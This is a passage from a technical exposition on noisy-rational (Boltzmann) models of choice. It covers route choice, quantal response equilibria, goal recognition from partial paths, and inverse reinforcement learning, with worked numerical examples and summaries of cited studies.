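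The exact average gives the expressway a probability of 49%, which is also wrong for this driver. That figure fits someone who hears a traffic report before leaving and takes the expressway on 98% of clear days and 0.2% of jammed ones.

| Treatment of chance | Probability of the expressway at T = 1 |
|---|---|
| 2008 approximation | 96% |
| Exact 2008 formula | 49% |
| Entropy of choices and outcomes | 42% |
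| Causal entropy | 27% |

The main theoretical argument for the causal model is a proof by Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey that it has the best worst-case accuracy, measured by log probability, among predictors that use the chance process and the observed averages but no information about the future. They also tested it on three simulated agents that chased or avoided each other on a four-by-four grid, where attempted moves often failed. The causal model consistently predicted the agents' actions better than the path-weighted model did. The data were not simply generated from the causal model, because the agents followed optimal policies with randomly varying planning horizons, but the test gives no evidence about people.

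### Drivers who slow each other down

Other planners also make costs uncertain, but unlike a fixed chance process, they respond to each other's choices. Each driver's choice, for example, depends on the traffic, which consists of all the drivers' choices. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, proposed quantal response equilibrium as a solution. In its logit form, every player chooses with exponential weights based on expected costs, and those expectations match how the others actually choose. The distribution is a fixed point, meaning that players who expect it will choose according to it.

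Suppose route 1 takes 10 + 10p minutes when a share p of drivers uses it, and route 2 always takes 12 minutes. The equilibrium share satisfies

p = 1 / (1 + exp((10p − 2)/T))

The left side rises with p and the right side falls, so there is exactly one solution at each temperature.

| T (minutes) | Share on route 1 | Time on route 1 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.20 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
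| 1 | 0.29 | 12.9 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 14.0 | 12.8 |
| Very high | 0.50 | 15.0 | 13.5 |

In the single-planner model, a temperature near zero puts everybody on the fastest route. Here, drivers split 20% to 80%, because the two routes then take equally long. This split is a Nash equilibrium, in which no driver can gain by switching alone. McKelvey and Palfrey prove that logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria as the errors vanish.

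Congestion also limits the effect of noise. If route 1 always took 12 minutes, drivers would split evenly at any positive temperature. With congestion, each extra driver slows route 1 and discourages others from taking it, so its share at T = 2 is only 0.34.

We can't always find the equilibrium by letting drivers respond repeatedly to the latest traffic. At T = 2, the routes are equally fast when a share of 0.20 of drivers take route 1, so half the drivers choose it next time. Route 1 then takes 15 minutes, so its share drops to 0.18, then rises to 0.52, and keeps swinging. If the share moves only halfway towards the new response each time, it quickly settles at 0.34.

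There can also be several equilibria if a route gets better as more people use it, as it might for cyclists who feel safer in numbers. If route 1 takes 17 − 10p minutes and route 2 takes 12, there are three equilibria at T = 1, with route 1's share at 0.007, 0.5 or 0.993. The middle one is unstable, since a small rise in the share attracts more cyclists. Above T = 2.5, only the even split remains. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, describe the same pattern in games where players gain from high effort only if everyone makes it. The temperature and the costs therefore may not be enough to determine behaviour, although they are for a single planner with a finite Z.

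Researchers have also combined equilibrium with causal entropy. In *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2013) use causal entropy to compute equilibrium strategies in games with several moves. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies it to mean-field games, in which each agent responds to the overall behaviour of a very large population.

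### Randomising once or at every decision

When a game or a trip involves several decisions, the modeller must choose when the noise enters. The planner could randomise once, over complete strategies that specify what to do in every situation, or randomise afresh at each decision.

In the example of the expressway with an exit, the driver has three strategies: take the back streets (average cost 4), take the expressway and stay on it even if there is a jam (5), or take it and leave if there is a jam (3). Randomising once over these strategies at T = 1 gives the expressway 76%, close to the 73% from the soft Bellman equations, but the two models differ more on what the driver does in a jam. Staying costs 4 more than leaving, so a driver who decides on the spot stays in only 1.8% of jams. Before the trip, planning to stay adds only 2 to the average cost because the jam may not happen, so a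 driver who randomises once stays in 12% of jams. Randomising over whole strategies makes mistakes more common in unlikely situations, because those mistakes add little to the average cost. If jams happened on one trip in ten, the driver who randomises once would stay in 40% of them.

McKelvey and Palfrey introduced the version with fresh noise at each decision in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998), calling it agent quantal response equilibrium. It treats a player's later decisions as those of a separate, noisy agent, so the player judges each action by its average cost given that later noise. Causal entropy differs slightly because it uses the soft minimum cost, which is the average cost minus T times the entropy of later choices.

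The difference matters when one action leaves more choices open than another. In the earlier example, two of the three equal paths from A to B share a first road. Causal entropy gives each path a probability of one third, while the agent version gives the separate path one half and the other two one quarter each, as action weighting did. If the driver picked among all three paths at a single junction, the agent version would give each one third. It therefore violates the invariance principle, under which behaviour should not depend on how we divide the same strategic choice into moves.

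### What experiments on games show

In many experiments, people depart from Nash equilibrium in the direction that the noisy model predicts. One example is the volunteer's dilemma, where everyone in a group benefits if at least one member pays a cost. Larger groups give each person more reason to leave the job to others. With a benefit of 0.8 and a cost of 0.2, the chance that nobody volunteers in the symmetric Nash equilibrium rises from 12.5% in groups of three to 22% in groups of twelve. In an experiment reported by Goeree and colleagues, this chance instead fell steadily as groups grew. The logit model predicts that it approaches zero in very large groups, because noise keeps each person's chance of volunteering above a minimum.

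A pricing experiment provides a stronger test because the researchers took the temperature from an earlier experiment on a different game. Two sellers chose prices between 60 and 160. The seller with the higher price had to match the lower one and sold less. Nash equilibrium predicts a price of 60 no matter how much the higher-priced seller loses in sales.

| Sales of the higher-priced seller, relative to the other | Nash price | Logit average | Observed average |
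|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 | 78 | About 69 |
| 80% | 60 | 128 | 121 |

When undercutting brings little gain, one seller's occasional high prices make it worthwhile for the other to charge more, which encourages still higher prices. Noise therefore moves the average price far above the Nash price, and both sellers earn more. For a single planner, a higher temperature can never improve the average result.

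The exponential form does less well in the centipede game. Two players take turns. Each turn, a player either ends the game by taking the larger share of a pot or passes, which doubles the pot and gives the other player the next turn. In a four-stage version, Nash equilibrium requires the first player to take the money immediately. Only 7% did so, and players who reached the next three stages took it 38%, 64% and 75% of the time.

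Noise helps explain this pattern, since passing early is sensible if others are likely to pass later. But no single temperature fits every stage. At the last stage, passing costs the player 160 cents, and the observed rate implies a temperature of about 146 cents. At the first stage, given how others played, passing was worth about 80 cents more than taking, and the observed rate implies a temperature of about 31 cents. Errors seem to grow with the stakes, as Fosgerau and Bierlaire found with travel times. For this reason, Goeree and colleagues illustrate the game with a rule based on ratios of payoffs. It predicts taking rates of 16%, 27%, 37% and 69%, which rise across stages as observed, but too slowly in the middle.

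### How much a free temperature can explain

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, prove that if the modeller is free to choose the distribution of errors, the general theory can fit any behaviour in a game where players move once and simultaneously, as long as every action has some chance of being chosen. For example, suppose one option pays 1 and another pays 2. If a player overestimates the first option by 2 nine times out of ten and underestimates it by 18 the tenth time, the errors average zero, yet the player picks the worse option 90% of the time.

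Goeree and colleagues reply that applied work assumes independent errors with the same distribution for every option, which excludes such cases. Their 2005 paper on regular quantal response equilibrium instead restricts the choice rule directly. It requires, among other conditions, that better options be more probable and that improving an option raise its probability.

The logit form satisfies these conditions, but with a free temperature it can still fit a range of outcomes in simple games. In the two-route example, any share between 0.2 and 0.5 fits some temperature, so a single observation in that range is a weak test. A second observation at the same temperature is much more informative. If 30% of drivers use route 1, T must be about 1.18 minutes. The model then predicts that 70% will use route 1 if route 2 slows to 18 minutes. Without a known temperature, the prediction would be only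 that the share lies between 50% and 80%.

Haile and colleagues observe that studies typically estimate a new temperature for each version of a game, rather than testing whether one value fits them all. When researchers have held the temperature fixed, the results have been mixed. One value explained behaviour across versions of a pricing game called the traveller's dilemma, but a formal test on auctions rejected a constant error distribution, and another comparison found that a fixed temperature predicted poorly across different games. The best-fitting temperature also changes as players gain experience. Goeree and colleagues accept that there is no general reason to expect a value from one experiment to apply to another with different people and payments.

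## Inferring a goal from part of a path

An observer usually has to infer a person's goal before the person reaches it. Bayes's rule needs the probability of the observed part of the path under each possible goal, but the Boltzmann formula assigns probabilities only to complete paths. For each goal, we therefore add up the probabilities of all complete paths that begin with the observed part.

### The probability of an unfinished path

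Suppose the observed part leads from a start to the agent's current position, and the goal might be g. The weight of each complete path that begins this way is exp(−cost so far/T) times the weight of the rest of the path. The weights of all the possible remainders add up to Z(current to g). Dividing by the total weight of all paths from the start to g gives

P(observed part | g) = exp(−cost so far/T) · Z(current to g) / Z(start to g)

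One backward pass from g gives both Z values. If we write C for the soft minimum cost and take −T times the logarithm of both sides, we get

−T ln P(observed part | g) = cost so far + C(current to g) − C(start to g)

At low temperatures, C is close to the lowest cost, so the right-hand side is close to the detour, meaning the cost so far plus the lowest remaining cost, minus the lowest cost from the start. The probability of the observed part is roughly exp(−detour/T).

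For example, a walker leaves home for either a café, 10 minutes away by the quickest route, or a library, 12 minutes away. After five minutes the walker reaches a corner that is 6 minutes from the café and 11 minutes from the library. The detour is 5 + 6 − 10 = 1 minute for the café and 5 + 11 − 12 = 4 minutes for the library. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of the café are exp(3/T).

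For each goal, the observer must subtract the cost of the best path from start to goal. Otherwise the observer would compare total times of 11 and 16 minutes and count the café's closeness to home as evidence from the walk. People may well visit nearby places more often, but that belongs in the prior probabilities.

The cost so far is the same for both goals, so it cancels when we compare the goals. If the walker had spent an extra five minutes circling the block before reaching the same corner, the odds would be the same. This holds at any temperature, as long as neither the costs nor the temperature depends on the goal. It fails if, say, people on their way to catch a train mind delays more than people on their way to a park, because circling the block is then evidence for the park.

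### Confidence and the assumed temperature

The same two detours can be strong or weak evidence, depending on T.

| T (minutes) | Odds for the café | Probability of the café |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 403 to 1 | 99.8% |
| 1 | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 1.8 to 1 | 65% |

(At T = 5 the number of available routes also matters, and the last row assumes that it has shrunk by about the same factor for both goals.)

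An observer who assumes too low a temperature will be overconfident. If walkers have a temperature of 5 minutes and the observer assumes 0.5, the observer will be 99.8% sure that the walker is going to the café in cases like this one, but wrong about a third of the time. Halving the assumed temperature squares the odds, so a moderate error in T can turn a reasonable guess into near-certainty.

When the priors are equal, the goal with the smaller detour is the best guess at every temperature. With unequal priors, the best guess can depend on the temperature. For example, if the library is nine times as popular as the café, the café's probability is 69% at T = 1 but 17% at T = 5.

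### Two planner calls per goal

Problems such as stacking blocks or delivering parcels have too many states for a backward pass. In their 2010 method, Ramírez and Geffner use ordinary planning programs instead, which search for one low-cost plan. They run the planner twice for each goal. The first run looks for the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions in the right order, and the second looks for the cheapest plan that does not. If Δ is the first cost minus the second, the likelihood is

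P(observations | g) = 1 / (1 + exp(Δ/T))

This is a logistic function, obtained by giving each of the two plans a Boltzmann weight and scaling the weights to sum to one. It equals one half when the plans have equal cost, approaches one when the plan that avoids the observed actions costs much more than the plan that includes them, and approaches zero when it costs much less.

A standard planner has no option for requiring observed actions, so Ramírez and Geffner add markers to the planning problem. Each observed action switches on its own marker, but only if the marker for the previous observed action is already on. They ask the planner for one plan that reaches the goal with the last marker on and another that reaches it with that marker off. The observations can have gaps, because the planner fills in any actions the observer missed.

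The new method ranks the goals sensibly in the 11-by-11 grid where the 2009 method ruled out all of them. After six steps, the observed moves give an agent heading for goal A a cost 3.17 higher than the best alternative, compared with only 0.83 higher for goal C. At T = 1, the likelihoods are 0.04 and 0.30, which makes C 7.6 times as probable as A. Goals A, B and C are the most probable for the first three steps, C and D are the most probable after step 7, and by step 11 the true goal, E, is the only likely one.

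Ramírez and Geffner also tested the method in six domains, including spelling words with blocks, moving parcels and preparing meals. With an optimal planner, the true goal was always among the top-ranked goals once the observer had seen at least half of the actions. When the observer had seen only a tenth, the true goal was still top-ranked in 75% to 100% of problems, depending on the domain. Ties make this last result less impressive, since an average of 6 out of 20 words tied for first at that stage in the blocks problems.

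The optimal planner took an average of 20 to 35 minutes on each blocks problem. A planner that stopped at the first plan it found took under a minute, but when half of the actions were visible, it ranked the true word first in only 54% of problems. In four of the six domains, the observed actions came from optimal plans. Only the other two domains, which had two and three possible goals, tested whether the new method could tolerate mistakes, which was the reason for developing it.

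The formula also doesn't account for the number of plans. Ramírez and Geffner give the example of a goal with four equally good plans, only one of which includes the observed actions. The likelihood should be one quarter, but their formula gives one half because it compares just one plan that includes the actions with one that doesn't.

### A simpler cost difference

Masters and Sardina, in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning*, replace the cost of the best plan that avoids the observations with the cost of the best plan overall. Δ is then the extra cost of following the observations. They prove that, for routes on a map, this changes Δ only if every optimal path to the goal passes through the observed points. If the observed path is inefficient, or the agent had an equally good alternative, some optimal path avoids those points, so the two costs are equal.

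They illustrate the exception with a grid that allows only horizontal and vertical moves. Goal M is ten steps due north of the start, and goals L and R are five steps west and east of M. The agent walks north. Only one path to M is optimal, and avoiding it would raise the cost from 10 to 12, so the original formula has Δ = −2 for M. For L and R it has Δ = 0, because equally good paths avoid the observed points. The original formula therefore favours M, while the simpler one does not distinguish between the three goals.

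Masters and Sardina regard this as a corner case, and it never came up in their randomly generated problems. But the example also shows a larger loss of information in both formulas. L and R each have 3,003 optimal paths, of which only 252, or 8%, begin with five steps north. At a temperature near zero, the exact likelihood gives M a probability of 86%, while the original formula gives it 50% and the simpler one 33%. Masters and Sardina make a similar point with a layout in which one goal has two optimal paths and another has 3,003, yet both formulas give the two goals the same probability.

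The simpler formula is much faster because the best cost from the start does not depend on the observations, so the observer has to calculate it only once. In all 180 problems with inefficient paths through connected rooms, it gave the same probabilities as the original formula. The average time per problem fell from 14–35 seconds to 2–7 seconds, depending on how much of the path the observer saw.

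Masters and Sardina also prove that the ranking of the goals depends only on the start and the agent's current position, because the cost of the path so far cancels out. Airport security staff could therefore map in advance, for each entrance, where a particular boarding gate becomes a visitor's most probable destination. They would then need to follow only the visitors who reach those places.

### When wandering makes the observer surer

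In *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, Masters and Sardina (2019) discovered a stranger defect in the logistic formula. The observer can become more confident about the walker's goal after the walker behaves less efficiently, whichever goal is the true one. With detours of 1 and 4 minutes and T = 1, the logistic likelihoods are 0.269 and 0.018, and the café's probability is 93.7%. If the walker then circles the block for five minutes and returns to the same corner, the detours grow to 6 and 9 minutes, and the café's probability rises to 95.2%.

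This happens because the logistic function is almost exponential for large detours but flattens out for small ones. Adding the same amount to both detours moves them into the region where the curve is exponential, so the ratio of the likelihoods grows. Masters and Sardina prove that the leading goal's probability always rises when every goal's detour grows by the same amount. In one of their examples, an agent keeps looping back to the same spot, and at T = 10 the leading goal's probability rises from 42% on the first visit to 48% on the tenth.

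Using exp(−detour/T) without the logistic function removes the defect. The café's probability is then 95.3% both before and after the circling, consistent with the exact likelihood. However, Masters and Sardina want the observer's confidence to fall, because someone who wanders probably cares little about path cost. They describe an agent that zigzags among three goals. At T = 1, the logistic formula gives one goal a probability of 98% and then, about six steps later, gives a different goal more than 99%. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead, or one trying to deceive the observer, could move like this.

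Their remedy adjusts β to the behaviour. For each goal, they divide the lowest cost of reaching it from the start by the lowest cost of a path that fits the observations. They raise the highest of these ratios to a power γ to get β. That ratio is 1 if the path so far is efficient for at least one goal. For the walker, it is 10/11 before the circling and 10/16 after it. With γ = 2, β falls from 0.83 to 0.39, and the café's probability falls from 92% to 76%.

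This rule gives the desired pattern, but it doesn't follow from the model, and its results depend on the unit of cost. The ratio is a pure number, so β is the same whether we measure costs in minutes or in seconds. But the detours differ by 180 in seconds instead of 3 in minutes, so using seconds would make the observer practically certain of the café even after the circling.

Bayes's rule alone produces a similar effect when the observer is unsure of the temperature. Suppose T is equally likely to be 1 or 5 minutes. Averaging exp(−detour/T) over the two values gives the café a probability of 72% before the circling and 65% after it. Wasting five minutes is much more probable at T = 5 than at T = 1, so the circling is evidence for the higher temperature, and at that temperature the walker's detours are weaker evidence about the goal.

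### Giving recent steps more weight

We can also calculate a detour step by step. Each step adds its own cost minus the amount by which it reduces the lowest possible remaining cost, so an efficient step adds nothing. All steps count equally, so a wrong turn ten minutes ago counts as much against a goal as a wrong turn just now. This is a poor assumption for people who change their minds on the way.

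Duhamel, Maynard and Kabanza (2020), in *Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition*, trained neural networks to learn how much weight to give each step. The inputs were how much each step reduced the lowest remaining cost to each goal. The data came from video of pedestrians on a street outside a shop, with 391 paths for training, 98 for testing and five possible destinations. The network predicted destinations more accurately than both Masters and Sardina's formula and a network that received only the pedestrians' positions. So did a version that used straight-line distances and therefore needed no planner.

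Part of this advantage may come from learning which destinations were popular, which has little to do with how people plan. The networks could learn this because the training and test paths came from the same street, while the formula normally gives every destination the same prior probability.

Duhamel and colleagues removed this advantage in a second experiment, which used game maps that were not in the networks' training data and simulated agents that sometimes took wrong steps. On 16-by-16 grids, the network with planned costs still beat the formula, but the version with straight-line distances did worse. On larger grids, the network with planned costs became too hard to train, and the straight-line version was the most accurate.

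### Goals in open space

For open space, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use Bayesian inverse motion planning. Each possible goal is a region. In their model, the agent picks a region at random, then an end point within it, and then a path from the Boltzmann distribution for that end point. A constant sets the weight of the obstacle term relative to the smoothness term in a path's cost. The observer sees the agent's position at each moment with Gaussian measurement error.

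The sampling algorithm adjusts random paths using the slope and curvature of the cost, as an optimizer would, but adds noise so that the paths don't all settle at a minimum. The observer needs the algorithm's estimate of Z for the same reason that we subtracted the cost of the best path from the start to the goal. Without it, a goal behind a wall would look improbable simply because every path to it has a high cost.

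The inference uses 600 hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a complete path to it. When a new observation arrives, the algorithm does three things to each hypothesis:

- It moves the path's position at that moment close to the observed position.
- It changes the hypothesis's weight according to how well the path explains the observation and how probable the altered path is.
- It adjusts the rest of the path to fit.

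The probability of a goal is the fraction of the total weight that falls on hypotheses with that goal. The unfinished parts of the paths also predict where the agent will move next.

The 45 test trajectories came from five scenes, which included scattered obstacles, a maze and a tunnel. Each scene had three goals, with three trajectories to each goal. Where there was more than one plausible way through the obstacles, the trajectories took different ways. The researchers compared their method with two simpler ones. The greedy method favours whichever goal is closest to the agent's latest position. The Gaussian method applies the Laplace approximation around the lowest-cost path to each goal and ignores measurement error.

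The predictions were evaluated by the average probability given to the true goal and by the Brier score. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between each goal's predicted probability and its outcome, which is 1 for the true goal and 0 for the others, so lower is better.

| Part of path seen | Method | Probability of true goal | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | Greedy | 0.42 | 0.67 |
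| | Gaussian | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| | Sampling | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| One quarter | Greedy | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| | Gaussian | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| | Sampling | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| One third | Greedy | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| | Gaussian | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| | Sampling | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| One half | Greedy | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| | Gaussian | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| | Sampling | 0.79 | 0.33 |

An observer who gave each of the three goals a probability of one third would have a Brier score of 0.67. After a fifth of the path, the Gaussian method gave the true goal a higher average probability than the other two methods did, but its Brier score was no better than this observer's. The method must therefore often have been very confident in the wrong goal. When an agent goes round the obstacles on a side that the Gaussian leaves out, the method assigns its path an extremely low probability under its true goal.

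By the halfway point the Gaussian method was ahead on both measures, with a Brier score of 0.25 against 0.33 for sampling. One likely reason is that the agent has passed many of the obstacles by then, so the Gaussian method ignores fewer remaining routes around them, while the sampling method still has random error from its limited number of hypotheses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want a faster and more accurate approximation. On these results, sampling is most useful to an observer who has to act early, such as a robot that must keep out of someone's way.

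### Separate temperatures for the plan and the movement

So far a single temperature has covered every kind of mistake. But a person with unsteady hands may still choose sensible plans, and a graceful mover may choose foolish ones. Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, split behaviour into two levels. A plan is a sequence of operations such as "pick up the cup, put it on the shelf", and a movement is the detailed motion that carries it out. The probability of an observed movement is then a sum over plans:

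P(movement | goal) = Σ P(plan | goal) · P(movement | plan)

Both factors on the right have the Boltzmann form, each with its own temperature. In the revised version of the paper, the cost of a plan is the soft minimum of the costs of the movements that can carry it out, so a plan has a lower cost if there are many easy ways to perform it.

If the two temperatures are equal, the distinction disappears. The weight of a plan, exp(−soft minimum cost/T), then equals the normalising constant for its movements, and the two cancel when we multiply the factors. This leaves one Boltzmann distribution over complete movements, with the planner's usual way of generating movements as the default.

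When the temperatures differ, the inferred goal can change. Suppose someone with shaky hands carries two books from a table to a shelf, one at a time. If the goal is just to clear the table, carrying both books together would save six seconds. The goal might instead be to shelve them in a particular order, which we assume requires carrying them separately. The shakiness is equally probable under both goals, so it cancels when we compare them.

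If we use a temperature of 5 seconds for everything to allow for the shakiness, someone clearing the table would carry the books separately 23% of the time, and with equal priors the probability of shelving in order is 81%. If we keep 5 seconds for the movement but use 1 second for the choice of plan, someone clearing the table would almost never carry the books separately, and the probability rises to 99.8%.

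Zandonati and colleagues use this model to teach robots from one to three demonstrations. Each hypothesis about the demonstrator's intention is a short program that takes the objects in a scene and produces goals, an order for achieving them, and constraints. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, proposes the programs. A planner scores each program by how probable the demonstrations would be if that program were the true intention, and the vision-language model uses the scores to propose better programs.

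The first version of the paper, from August 2025, treats all feasible movements as equally probable, so only the choice of plan gives evidence about the goal. The researchers call this the zero-temperature limit in an appendix, but their proof takes β to zero, which makes the movement temperature infinite. For plans, β is 0.05 and each operation adds 80 to the cost, so one unnecessary operation makes a plan about 55 times less probable. They chose this β to smooth out large differences in cost between plans and did not fit it to people's behaviour.

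They tested this version on 35 simulated tasks of moving coloured shapes around a table. One task was to move the smallest object to the centre. After a single demonstration in which that object was an orange triangle, the leading hypotheses were "place the triangle in the middle" and "place all orange objects in the middle". A different temperature would not have helped, because these hypotheses and the correct one all called for the same action in that scene. After three demonstrations with different objects, the leading hypothesis was the correct one.

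On the 25 easier tasks with three demonstrations, the inferred programs succeeded in new scenes 59% of the time, compared with 22% for programs that the vision-language model wrote without feedback from the planner. The revised paper adds tests on a real robot arm, where the success rate exceeded that of planning with a vision-language model alone by 34 percentage points after one demonstration and 28 points after three. These comparisons test the whole cycle of proposing, scoring and revising programs, so they do not measure how much of the gain comes from having two temperatures.

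## Estimating costs and temperature from observed paths

As the walk to the café or the library showed, an observer needs a good value for T to infer a traveller's goal. The observer can estimate T by watching many complete trips. If the traveller's costs are also unknown, the observer has to estimate both T and the costs from those trips, and can determine them only up to a common scale factor.

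### Fitting the temperature to known costs

Suppose the commuter makes 100 trips: 60 by the 10-minute route, 30 by the 11-minute route and 10 by the 13-minute route. The maximum-likelihood estimate of T is the value under which these trips are most probable. If the n trips are independent and β is 1/T, the logarithm of their probability is

−β · (total observed cost) − n ln Z

Since the derivative of ln Z in β is minus the model's average cost, as before, the derivative of the whole expression is

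n · (model's average cost − observed average cost)

This is zero when the two averages are equal. The second derivative is −n times the variance of cost, which is negative, so there is only one maximum.

The observed mean excess is (30 × 1 + 10 × 3)/100, or 0.6 minutes. The model matches this mean at a temperature T of about 1.63 minutes, where it predicts 59, 32 and 9 trips. The estimate of T is still rather uncertain after a hundred trips, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 to 2.5 minutes. If all the trips had taken the quickest route, the estimate would be zero.

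The estimate depends only on the average cost of the trips. A commuter who took the 10-minute route 40 times and the 11-minute route 60 times, but never the slowest route, would also have a mean excess of 0.6 and an estimated T of 1.63. The model would be wrong about this commuter, because it predicts that the quickest route is the most common. An observer should compare the predicted and observed frequencies before trusting a fitted temperature.

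### Learning the costs as well

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring an agent's rewards or costs from its behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues assume that a path's cost is a weighted sum of features, which in their taxi study were 22 counts of miles and turns of different kinds. If w is the list of weights, already divided by T, the path's probability is proportional to exp(−w · features). The derivative of the average log-likelihood with respect to each weight is

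model's average count − observed average count

The forward pass described earlier gives the model's averages. If the model predicts more left turns than the drivers make, the cost weight on left turns has to rise. At the maximum of the likelihood, every average in the model matches the corresponding average in the observed paths.

For example, suppose the 11-minute route has one left turn and the other two routes have none. The fit above used only travel time and predicted 32 left turns in 100 trips, but the commuter made 30, so the weight on left turns rises from zero. The best fit has weights of 0.597 per minute and 0.096 per left turn, which makes a left turn about as bad as 10 extra seconds. (With so few trips, the weight on turns is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The fit is exact, but that is no evidence for the model, because two weights can reproduce any positive frequencies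 on these three routes.)

When each action has only one possible result, the log-likelihood has no false local maxima, though several sets of weights may fit equally well if some features always occur together. If the drivers' true cost is a weighted sum of the same features, a model that matches their feature averages also matches their average cost under the true weights, even if the observer has inferred different weights. Assuming perfect planning would leave the weights much less certain, because every route is optimal when all the weights are zero.

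### Behaviour fixes only the ratio of cost to temperature

The weight of 0.597 per minute is the cost of a minute divided by T. We can't separate the two using trips like these, however many we observe, because multiplying every cost and T by the same positive number k doesn't change the probability of any path. The exponent becomes −k·cost/(kT), which equals −cost/T, so each path's weight and the sum Z stay the same. In the causal-entropy model, working backwards from the goal shows that every Q and C is also multiplied by k. The action probabilities depend on Q/T and C/T, so they stay the same too.

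An outside unit can separate cost from temperature. If the commuter minds a minute of driving only for the time lost, its cost is one minute and T is 1/0.597, or 1.67 minutes. Ziebart and colleagues converted their drivers' weights into seconds by assuming an interstate speed of 65 miles per hour, so that an interstate mile costs 55 seconds. On that scale, each road segment had a fixed cost of 1.4 seconds in addition to the costs of its other features. The conversion is reliable only if drivers mind an interstate mile purely for the time it takes.

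Even without such a unit, the ratios between one person's weights are meaningful, like the 10 seconds for a left turn. We can also compare people who share a cost function. Suppose a second commuter splits 100 trips 45, 35 and 20. Fitting these trips to travel time gives a temperature of 3.7 minutes, 2.3 times the first commuter's. If a lost minute bothers both of them equally, the second is 2.3 times as noisy. But the same trips would fit someone who is just as careful as the first commuter and minds lost time less than half as much.

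Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, deal with the same ambiguity in two-player zero-sum games where both players follow the logit equilibrium. They first estimate how often each player chooses each action. The logarithms of the ratios between these frequencies are linear in the payoff weights divided by T, so ordinary least squares estimates that quotient. They then assume that the Euclidean length of the weight vector is known, and divide it by the length of the estimated quotient to get T. This works if the observed choices give enough independent equations to determine every weight and the players do not choose uniformly at random.

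They tested the method on simulated games with a true temperature of 2 and weights of length 1. With 10,000 observations, its average error in the weights was 0.12. A standard method had an error of 0.14 when given the correct temperature, 0.50 when it assumed a temperature of 1, and 1.04 when it assumed 4. The two larger errors are almost entirely errors of scale, because assuming half the true temperature halves the estimated weights, which moves a vector of length 1 by 0.5, and assuming twice the true temperature doubles them, which moves it by 1. The new method avoided these errors because it was given the correct length. Virk and colleagues show that overestimating the length by some factor overestimates the temperature by the same factor but leaves the relative weights correct. Fixing the length is therefore a convention for reporting the temperature, unless the length is known from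 another source.

### What survives a wrong temperature

If a wrong temperature only rescales the inferred costs, it should do little harm to conclusions that don't depend on scale. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make this exact. They define a behavioural model as a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The observer assumes a model f, but the agent follows another model g. They call f robust to this error if it meets four conditions:

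- Whenever f applied to one reward function gives the same policy as g applied to another, the two reward functions are equivalent.
- Every policy that g can produce, f can produce too.
- If the agent did follow f, the observer would always infer a reward function equivalent to the true one.
- f and g are different.

They use two standards for whether two reward functions are equivalent. The stricter standard requires both to give the same ranking of all policies by expected total reward. The looser one requires only that both have the same optimal policies.

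They call the action-weighted model Boltzmann-rational. They prove that, in this model, a wrong temperature is the only observer error that preserves the ranking of policies for every reward function. The looser standard, which requires only that the inferred optimal policies be correct, allows many more errors. It is met as long as the agent takes every action with some positive probability and takes the best actions most often.

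The fixed-rate commuter meets that looser requirement, taking the 10-, 11- and 13-minute routes with probabilities of 0.71, 0.145 and 0.145. An observer who assumes a Boltzmann commuter with T = 1 correctly infers that the 10-minute route is best, but wrongly infers that each of the others is 1.59 minutes slower. The observer would therefore wrongly rank the policy of always taking the 11-minute route equal to that of always taking the 13-minute route.

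The strict result also holds for maximum causal entropy. The inferred ranking stays correct if the observer assumes the wrong temperature, but not if the model is wrong in any other way. The looser result doesn't carry over, because a causal-entropy agent may prefer a worse action that leaves more good options open. Suppose one road leads to a single path of cost 10 and another to three paths of cost 10.5. At T = 1, the agent takes the second road 65% of the time. An observer who fits the action-weighted model to this behaviour wrongly concludes that the second road leads to the lowest-cost path. Skalse and Abate found no simple description of the errors that leave the inferred optimal policies correct under causal entropy.

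Errors in the discount factor, or in the probabilities of each action's outcomes, are more serious because they can lead all the standard models to the wrong optimal policies. Skalse and Abate (2024) found in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even a mild error can make the inferred reward function very wrong. In 2023, they had expected a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly correct conclusions.

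The reason is that some changes to the rewards have no effect on behaviour. We can give each state s a number Φ(s) and add γΦ(next state) − Φ(s) to the reward of each step, where γ is the discount factor. The added terms cancel along a path, except at its two ends, so the observer has no evidence about Φ. But they cancel only if γ is correct. If the observer assumes 1 and the true value is 0.99, a state with Φ = 1,000 keeps a spurious reward of 10 for every visit, and this error grows with Φ.

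### Few observations and overconfidence

These theorems assume unlimited data and an observer who can rescale the inferred rewards. With only a few observations and a fixed list of candidate rewards, a wrong temperature affects the conclusions, as it did for the café and the library. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues measured this effect in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* and tested fitting β separately for each kind of feedback a person gives a robot as a remedy. They studied demonstrations, choices between two paths, and decisions about when to stop the robot.

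The observer fits β by giving the person a known reward function to pursue and finding the value that makes the person's responses most probable. This is the same calculation as for the 100 trips, applied separately to each kind of feedback. In the paper's simulations on small grids, the observer used 20 calibration responses to fit β and then five new responses to infer an unknown reward function. When the simulated people were noisy, rewards inferred with the fitted β were much better than those inferred with the default β = 1, and about as good as those inferred with the true value.

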